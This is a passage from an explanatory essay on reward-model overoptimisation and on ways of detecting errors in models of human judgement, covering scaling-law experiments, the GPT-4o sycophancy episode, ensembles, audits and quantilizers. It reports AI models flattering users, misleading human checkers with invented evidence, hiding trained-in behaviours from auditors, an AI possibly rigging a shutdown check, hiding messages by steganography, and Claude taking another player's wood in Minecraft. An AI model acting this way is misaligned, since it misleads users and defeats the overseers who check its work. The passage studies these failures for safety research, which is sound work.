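Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure overoptimisation of this kind carefully. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

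The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score R in terms of

d = √KL

where KL is the divergence from the starting model, whose own average score they set to 0. For best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down.

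The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

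Researchers can usually find a curve that fits data they already have, so Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on results for up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and so gained less, but it overoptimised by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so d is not a comparable measure of optimisation across the two methods.

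Independent errors would make the gold score lag behind the proxy score but never fall, as in the example of the best of a thousand. Gao and colleagues think the fall is mainly an extrapolation error, arising from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length will keep rewarding it where extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues likewise attribute the fall to errors that depend on true value, since the two reward models they tested had light tails. They add that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails.

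With a synthetic judge, researchers can measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is another network, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Raters approved because, from their viewpoint, it seemed to hold the ball. A gold model trained on such ratings would also score this behaviour highly, and the experiment would count it as a success.

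The gold model and the proxies were also the same type of network, so they may have shared errors that would not show up in either score. The language models were too weak to work out a deliberate strategy against the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought later systems might be able to, and advised caution in extending their curves to them.

### Experiments since 2022

The same pattern has appeared in newer models than those Gao and colleagues used. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*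 (2026) found the pattern across training methods and model sizes, and notes that it can begin before a language model finishes its first pass through the training data.

Developers now also use language models as judges to grade answers against a written list of criteria for each question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions this way. A cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions with physician-written criteria.

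Both grades rose at first. The stronger judge's grade peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker judge's grade kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's grade fell 21.5 points from its peak.

The stronger judge is sometimes wrong too. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in one judge would only shift its curve up or down, whereas one judge's curve fell while the other's rose. A bias that grew as the answers changed could still produce that pattern, so they also looked at the answers and found that the model relied increasingly on a few templates. Many criteria were generic, such as whether an answer was well organised, which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the content. Scoring each step on a random subset of the criteria reduced the decline but didn't stop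 it.

More comparisons make overoptimisation less severe, but the benefit grows extremely slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. The gain at the peak grew in line with

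√(ln M)

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this quantity by only about 40%. Doubling it from there would take about 8 × 10^21 comparisons.

They also proved, for a simplified model, that the gain can't exceed a limit proportional to

√(min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed divergence from the starting model, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors instead. The law also held when noise reversed about a third of the gold model's labels, though the fit was slightly looser. Aouad and colleagues left two important tests for later, one with human preferences and one in which training changes the language model. Their experiments only selected or reweighted answers from an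 unchanged model.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

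OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weight can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The individual signals are the same, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

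The evidence OpenAI gives mostly suggests that the episode was a copied human error rather than a copying error, in which the signal would have misrepresented what users liked. Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. If people really do press thumbs-up for flattery, a signal that rewards flattery reproduces their judgement accurately, and collecting more ratings would not correct the error.

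Whether the users were wrong depends on which of their judgements counts. A person may enjoy praise for a business plan and later, after losing money on it, wish that somebody had pointed out the flaws. A thumbs-up given at the time records only the first judgement. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

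There may also have been copying errors. A signal that had learned to associate agreement with approval could have rewarded fawning that even the people who pressed the button would have disliked. OpenAI could check this by showing the same users a frank and a fawning answer side by side. If they chose the frank answer but the signal scored the fawning one higher, the error would be in the signal. Neither of the company's accounts reports such a comparison, so the share of each kind of error remains unknown.

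Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, judging it by a standard that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not capture. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

### When people rate the new answers

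An obvious remedy for a reward model that has gone out of date is to collect new ratings on the language model's latest answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning would predict if developers did this k times at equal distances along the way:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Four rounds would raise the gold score by about 1.4βd, but they wouldn't remove the part of the gap that comes from independent error. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the judge is as reliable in the last round as in the first. A gold model stays equally reliable because its parameters never change, but people may become less reliable if optimisation has changed the answers in ways that make them harder to judge.

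Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A language model had to either choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, or write a short program. Both tasks had known correct answers. For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human checker by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

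They then hired 35 people to check answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each. The checkers earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
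|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The checkers spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. But the trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the checkers wrote.

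Nobody had trained the models to deceive, and the rewards were ordinary. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. The models in the main experiments had exploited flaws in the reward, and people's judgement had similar flaws. The checkers had little time and the models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect could be quite different for experts or newer systems.

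During training, the language model had no contact with the checkers and could not change the reward, so the reward was "uninfluenceable" in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. Once developers collect fresh ratings, the language model's answers affect the judgements from which the next reward model will learn. About 65 of every 100 wrong answers to the questions would then go into the new data as good answers, compared with 41 before training. The next reward model would learn to score such answers highly, even if it copied its raters perfectly.

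Slower, more careful judgement would help. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues consider judgements of that quality too expensive to collect for large-scale training.

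## Methods for detecting errors in the model

Having people carefully judge every verdict a human model gives takes too long, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to detect errors. Most of their methods compare two things that ought to agree, such as a model and the person it copies, or two models trained on the same ratings. If the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that both are right, because they may have made the same mistake.

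### Telling the copy from the person

Christiano's test for a simulated brain uses a second program, called a distinguisher, which tries to tell the person's answers from the copy's. In an exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, Christiano suggested that the program building the copy should be about as capable as the distinguisher and should try to fool it. Engineers have trained image generators in a similar way. One network produces pictures, another tries to spot the fakes, and each improves by competing with the other.

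A distinguisher can find copying errors without anyone describing in advance what they will look like, but it can't find human errors that were copied accurately.

How many errors a distinguisher finds depends on the questions it uses. Suppose a copy of Anna goes wrong on one question in 10,000. A distinguisher that compares answers to 1,000 random questions has only about a 10% chance of encountering an error. Extrapolation errors are even harder to detect, because the distinguisher can only compare answers to questions that the real Anna has been able to consider. Christiano therefore wanted a distinguisher that could learn to detect the differences that matter.

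Christiano thought this would probably be easy for a powerful AI if the difference was really important, but he guessed that Yudkowsky would call it far too hard to count on. Yudkowsky replied that he might not be that pessimistic. He would not rely on a solution before anyone had found it, but he considered the approach promising, and networks that learn by competing gave him some hope that it would work in practice.

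Christiano himself worried that even a distinguisher as clever as the copy might be unable to tell a bad simulation from a good one. His example was steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary. A copy of Anna might, for instance, spell out a code by choosing between "big" and "large" in its sentences. Anna would never do this, so the copy is a poor one, but its sentences would look normal to the distinguisher.

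A distinguisher can also be too sensitive. No simulation is perfect, so a long answer will nearly always contain some trivial difference, and if the distinguisher catches every copy, the builders learn little about which copies are better. Christiano noted that competing networks are very finicky to train, partly for this reason. Limiting the copy to yes-or-no answers removes the problem. It would also leave the copy little room to hide a message, though testers would learn less from each answer.

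A distinguisher should easily detect a copy that seizes power, the kind Cohen and Hutter discuss, but it could miss a judge that undervalues one group of people by a few per cent.

### Checking the parts

Yudkowsky preferred to test simulated neurons and small circuits, to avoid creating simulated people just for testing. He thought it quite possible that if a reasonably clever examiner could not tell simulated cortical columns from real ones by their behaviour, a simulation of the whole person would be faithful too.

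Checks on small pieces are good at finding a fault in one kind of piece, such as a neuron that fires too late, but poor at finding a slight error that every piece shares, like the extra serotonin at each synapse in Yudkowsky's example. Engineers could look for shared errors without testing a whole brain by testing pieces of increasing size. Random errors would mostly cancel as the pieces grew, so a total error that kept growing in proportion to the size of the piece would suggest a shared error.

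The engineers would still have to know which quantity to measure. Some faults also don't exist in small pieces. For example, a moral judgement involves regions far apart in the brain, so two neighbouring columns can't reveal a fault in how those regions work together. To find one, the engineers would have to connect more and more of the brain. Testing larger pieces would be more informative but less safe, because nobody knows at what size a piece would start to have experiences.

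### Reward models that disagree

Developers who have no person to compare with can train several reward models and see whether they agree. Such a group is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. One takes the mean. Another takes the lowest score. A third takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

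R = mean − λ × variance

The variance measures how far apart the scores are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows how the three rules treat invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
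| Bad answer that fools all five | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If the choice is between the first two answers, the mean picks the bad one and the other two rules pick the good one. No rule helps with the third answer. As Coste and colleagues point out, taking the lowest score works only if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

The researchers tested the rules by repeating the gold-model experiment, in which a large reward model stands in for human judgement. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models trained on the same data, but from different random starting values and in a different order. People who rate answers often disagree, so in some tests the researchers also made a quarter of the labels wrong.

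When a program chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation completely, but the mean did not when labels were wrong. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the same protection required a penalty 20 times as large, and the language model then improved much less.

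These five reward models learned from a gold model's labels, and all started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human ratings for two of their three tasks and also varied the pretraining, the first stage in which a network learns from general text. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each network, for a total of 25 per size.

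On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on ratings of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as reinforcement learning changed the language model. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore not have revealed these differences.

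Summaries chosen by ensembles of reward models with varied pretraining beat summaries from the original language model 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles with the same pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

Some faults remained in every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the human ratings for a chat assistant were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All five members of each ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their data, but may all extend the same pattern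 to cases far from it, so an ensemble can be most confident about the answers least like its data.

Pretraining five networks takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, including ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in small added parts. The results with varied pretraining suggest a weakness in these designs, because members that share more of a network are likely to share more of its mistakes. Taking a vote among simulated copies of one person has the same weakness.

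### Asking the person when models disagree

An ensemble lowers an answer's score when its members disagree, but the system could instead refer the question to the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this and proved some limits on what can go wrong.

The imitator starts with a large collection of possible models of the person. It gives each one a probability, which it updates whenever it sees the person act. At every step, it considers only the models that are still reasonably probable. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These lowest figures usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses what is left as its probability of asking:

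P(ask) = 1 − Σ min P(a)

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of Anna assigns to it, and asks Anna the rest of the time. Suppose two models are plausible, and one gives a 90% chance that she would approve a plan while the other gives 60%. The imitator approves 60% of the time, refuses 10% of the time, and asks her the remaining 30%. If one model gave a 100% chance of approval and the other gave 0%, the imitator would always ask.

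Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would be unlikely if the person were always in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge stays below a certain limit. The limit applies even if nobody has said which events are dangerous. The imitator asks the person for help less often as it learns.

In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop fitting. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked her about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted recommendations in about three-eighths of those steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

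The proof assumes that a correct model of the person is in the collection from the start. This was true of the travel agent by design, but no one could be sure of it for neural networks meant to copy Anna. If every plausible model makes the same mistake, nothing prompts the imitator to ask. The method also does not prevent Anna's own mistakes, because an event she would probably have caused herself does not count as unlikely.

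Asking Anna, like any other correction from her, works only for questions she can answer, and a judge that keeps learning from her is no longer a fixed model.

### Harder tests for reward models

A reward model's accuracy on easy comparisons is a poor predictor of its accuracy on difficult ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Another part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

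The best model listed scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% at judging whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the previous version of the benchmark.

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts good results depends on how developers use the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The weakest ones gave worse results, but models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped, because they were built from a different language model than the one being trained.

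Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker connection between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement after training. They trained four language models against 13 reward models and used another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

Part of their explanation is that some errors do no harm, and some help. In one simulation, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all others −1. If the language model starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer, it soon gets stuck during training, giving that answer nearly every time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the language model learns to give the best answer without getting stuck. This error would still lower the reward model's score on an accuracy test.

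Shang and colleagues devised a measure that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answers still score below the language model's current average, since training is unlikely to favour them. This measure usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but could still predict them poorly. According to its developers, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging by individual users' preferences, is much more closely linked than other benchmarks to results after both selection and reinforcement learning.

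A test can also contain the same shortcuts as the models it checks. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searched RewardBench 2 for superficial features that separate right answers from wrong ones. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal was an almost certain sign of the right answer. Headings helped to identify the right answer in questions about facts, as did a teacherly opening sentence in mathematics. Length and formatting often identified the off-topic answers. An apologetic refusal is not always a misleading sign, because refusing is often the correct response to a dangerous request. But a reward model that had learned only to score apologies highly would pass the safety questions and then train a chatbot to refuse too much.

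A more reliable way to find such shortcuts is to change only one feature of an answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with five reward models, including the one that then led RewardBench 2. They took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model lengthen them from an average of about 171 words to 477. They then used each reward model to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one.

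An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models were instead more likely to reject a correct answer if it was long. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher. Fein and colleagues found other biases towards flattery, answers in a particular position and the writing style of particular language models. Models that led a benchmark could therefore still have faults that a simple experiment would expose.

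Somebody has to think of each experiment first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this work. A trained program proposes why a reward model preferred an answer, then tests that explanation by checking how the score differs for a changed version of the answer. Developers can use the biases it finds to make corrective training data. They still have to decide which explanations count as biases, since extra length, for example, sometimes makes an answer better.

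### Looking inside the model

A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, and the score depends on that list. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of the list that tracked doubt. They averaged the lists for answers with the doubtful opening, did the same for those answers without it, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, which they scaled to length 1. For any new answer with internal list h, they removed the part of h that lies along p:

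h′ = h − (p · h)p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new list, h′, is (0, 4). The reward model then calculates its score from h′, so it can no longer use the feature that p represents.

The method reduced the biases related to length, doubt and position without noticeably lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. Afterwards, the models scored confident answers higher where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and scored answers that expressed doubt higher where they couldn't. The method didn't work well for flattery or writing style. Fein and colleagues think no single direction captures these biases because they involve several features that also help to identify good answers.

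Unlike the testers in that experiment, who already knew which bias they wanted to find, investigators in an auditing exercise don't know what is wrong. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which researchers tried to discover a language model's hidden objectives. Its trainers had taught it 52 false beliefs about reward models, including that they favour chocolate in recipes even where it is unsuitable, and had then trained it to hide these beliefs.

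*Diff Mining* approaches the same problem by comparing a model before and after such training to find the tokens, meaning words or parts of words, that the trained model has become more likely to write. They included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the false beliefs, and several of the top tokens were forms of "AI". Someone who had never seen the list of beliefs would still have to work out what connected these words. The method also needs an earlier version of the model, which developers usually have for a reward model but would not have for an upload.

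Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how well an AI investigator could find hidden behaviours in language models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and then trained the models not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

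| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Most tools for inspecting the models' internals helped less than the best prompting methods. For models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples. Reward models also learn from examples, so this second result is probably more relevant to them.

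Sometimes a tool produced good evidence but the investigator failed to use it. It might call the tool too rarely, or fail to pick out the useful evidence from the rest. A stronger investigator could do better, since the one used, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when the study came out.

All these exercises use planted faults that most people would recognise as faults. Flattery stands out because the investigator knows a chatbot shouldn't flatter. If a judge had picked up a prejudice that the investigator shared, the investigator might see nothing odd in the evidence.

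### Describing the goal in more than one way

Machine-learning engineers usually hold back some data during training and test the model on it afterwards. A model that does well on data it has never seen has probably learned something general. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes doing the same with goals. The designers describe what they want in more ways than they need to, let the AI plan with some of the descriptions, and check the plan against the rest.

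For an AI that makes coffee, the goal might be that the user has a hot coffee on the desk within five minutes. The designers could leave other conditions out of the goal and use them to check the AI's plans, such as no loud noises, normal energy use in the building, and coffee made with the grounds in the cupboard. A plan to take a cup from a colleague's desk would achieve the goal but fail the condition about the grounds. This would show the designers that the goal had a gap, even if they hadn't thought of theft.

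One commenter described a real case from the game Minecraft in which someone asked the language model Claude Sonnet to collect wood, and it took the wood from another player's house. A held-back condition that other people's buildings stay standing would have caught this error.

The check stops working if the designers keep changing the goal until the plan passes, because they are then optimising for the held-back conditions too. A clever AI causes the same problem if it knows about the check and plans how to pass it. To avoid this, the proposal changes the AI's goal to "pursue g if g is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down", where g is the designers' main description. To find out which applies, the AI works out what plan it would make if it cared only about g, and checks whether that plan meets the held-back conditions.

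The AI might still rig the test. One commenter argued that an AI that prefers succeeding at g to shutting down has a reason to make sure the plan passes. The proposal's author compared the AI to a patient who wouldn't tamper with a medical test, because she needs the true result. The commenter replied that true information helps the patient get what she wants, but helps the AI only if it already wants what people really want. The author answered that the conditional goal gives the AI this reason to want the truth, and they did not settle the question. As a precaution, the proposal suggests making shutdown the more attractive outcome, so that if the AI did rig the test, it would do so in order to shut down.

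Another commenter warned about conditions that describe what the designers expect rather than what they want. An AI that found a better way of making coffee would fail the condition about the coffee grounds in the cupboard. The designers would lose some good ideas, which may be acceptable if they want to avoid bad ones.

This approach could also apply to a human model. An AI could plan using a model of Anna's verdict on the final outcome, while the designers hold back her verdicts on the individual steps as a check. If she approves of the outcome but would be appalled by the steps, the designers should re-examine the verdicts. But if both verdicts come from the same upload and it lacks the capacity for sympathy, both would be distorted, and they could agree perfectly despite the error.

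### When the checker makes the same mistake

A check is more useful when its mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose a model and a checker each answer yes-or-no questions and are each wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on only 1% of questions. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1.2%, compared with 10% for the model alone. If half of each one's mistakes come from a shared fault, that chance rises to about 5.8%. If they share all their mistakes, it is 10%, the same as without the check.

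Eisenstein and colleagues had this problem in their own experiment. They judged their results mainly with a larger reward model trained on the same ratings as the ensembles. When they used a general language model that had not been trained on those ratings, they found more cases in which further training had made the answers worse.

A human checker can help find errors a reward model made in copying human preferences, but may share the human errors it copied. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token reply to questions about values. The scores depended heavily on how a question was worded, in ways that resembled known human biases. A person who reads the same wording may therefore find the scores natural.

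Training on human answers can make a model less truthful than it is capable of being. Suppose an AI learns to inspect bridges from an engineer's reports. The engineer is right about most bridges, and on those an AI that reports what it finds will give the same answers as an AI that predicts what the engineer would write. But if a bridge has a crack that the engineer would miss, the first AI will report that the bridge is unsafe, while the second will report that it is safe, because the engineer would, even if it has detected the crack. If the engineer checks both reports, the second will look better.

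*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, an essay that grew out of work with Christiano, is about whether training would produce a program that answers honestly or one that predicts what people would say. Both programs fit the data perfectly if every human answer in it is correct. If some answers are wrong, only the program that predicts people fits perfectly, so mistakes in the data favour it.

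The program that imitates a person's answers may also be simpler than the honest one. It can pass the question to its internal model of a person as a string of characters and repeat the reply. The honest program has to interpret the question well enough to connect it with its information about the bridge. According to the essay, the honest program might reuse the understanding of language in that same model of a person, and so be no more complicated. But this would be difficult if the model simulated the person neuron by neuron. If the model included the person's mistakes, the honest program might reuse those too.

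One remedy the essay examines requires the two kinds of answer to match only on questions the person understands. The program then needs a way to tell which questions those are. It could easily meet the requirement by using a model of someone who understands nothing, because the answers would then not have to match on any question. The essay calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as nearly fatal to that version of the remedy.

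No event reveals a mistake about values the way a collapse can reveal a mistake in a bridge's design, regardless of what the engineer believes. In 1700, a slave owner's friends could have tested a copy of him by comparing its opinions with his. If they were slave owners too, they would have seen no error in its support for slavery.

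## Limiting and correcting errors that are missed

Some errors will get past every test the designers think of. Designers can limit the damage from errors in the model by having the AI optimise less hard. They can also let living people correct the goal after the AI has started work.

### Choosing from the top few per cent

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor for an AI called a quantilizer. An ordinary optimiser takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from an ordinary range of actions, such as everything Anna might do, weighted by how likely she is to do each one. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1% if q is 0.01.

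This can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the ordinary range. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the ordinary range) / q

If the ordinary range has an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 0.1. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, and the quantilizer reaches it only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. An optimiser has no such limit, because it may choose a harmful action every time, however rare that action is in the ordinary range. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm raises the score more.

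A quantilizer's limit is stricter than the usual limit on KL divergence from the starting model. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, training raised the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to at most one in ten million.

The three answers from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* show how the choice of q matters. The reward model scores C highest, then A, then B, but C is the worst answer. Applying a quantilizer to them gives these results:

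| q | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Choosing from the top half works very well, and choosing from the top 2% gives the worst answer every time. The designers can see the scores but not the true quality, so they don't know where to set the cutoff. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, warns that stronger selection will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

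### What the guarantee assumes

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an action's true value into its score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. He assumes that the people whose behaviour makes up the ordinary range have an average hidden loss of at most k. If the hidden part can do harm but never good, the quantilizer's average true value is at least

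average score − k/q

A quantilizer relies on people usually following the rules they forget to state. Anna might never tell a household robot not to tread on the cat, but she seldom treads on it herself. The guarantee is much weaker for mistakes that she makes often. If the score doesn't penalize those mistakes, the quantilizer may make them more often than she does, by a factor of up to 1/q.

The guarantee fails if ordinary actions can have large hidden benefits that offset large hidden harms, because a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. Carey showed that in this case only plain imitation of people has any guarantee. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the same results, describes this case as the realistic one for a fully general AI, because ordinary actions can have enormous effects in the distant future. It leaves open whether a quantilizer would suit some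 narrower but important tasks.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using recordings of people playing and scores that encouraged the wrong behaviour. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, so an optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated figure had to hop forwards but earned points for leaning, so the optimiser fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points. Quantilizers beat the optimisers in all three games. Compared with imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied.

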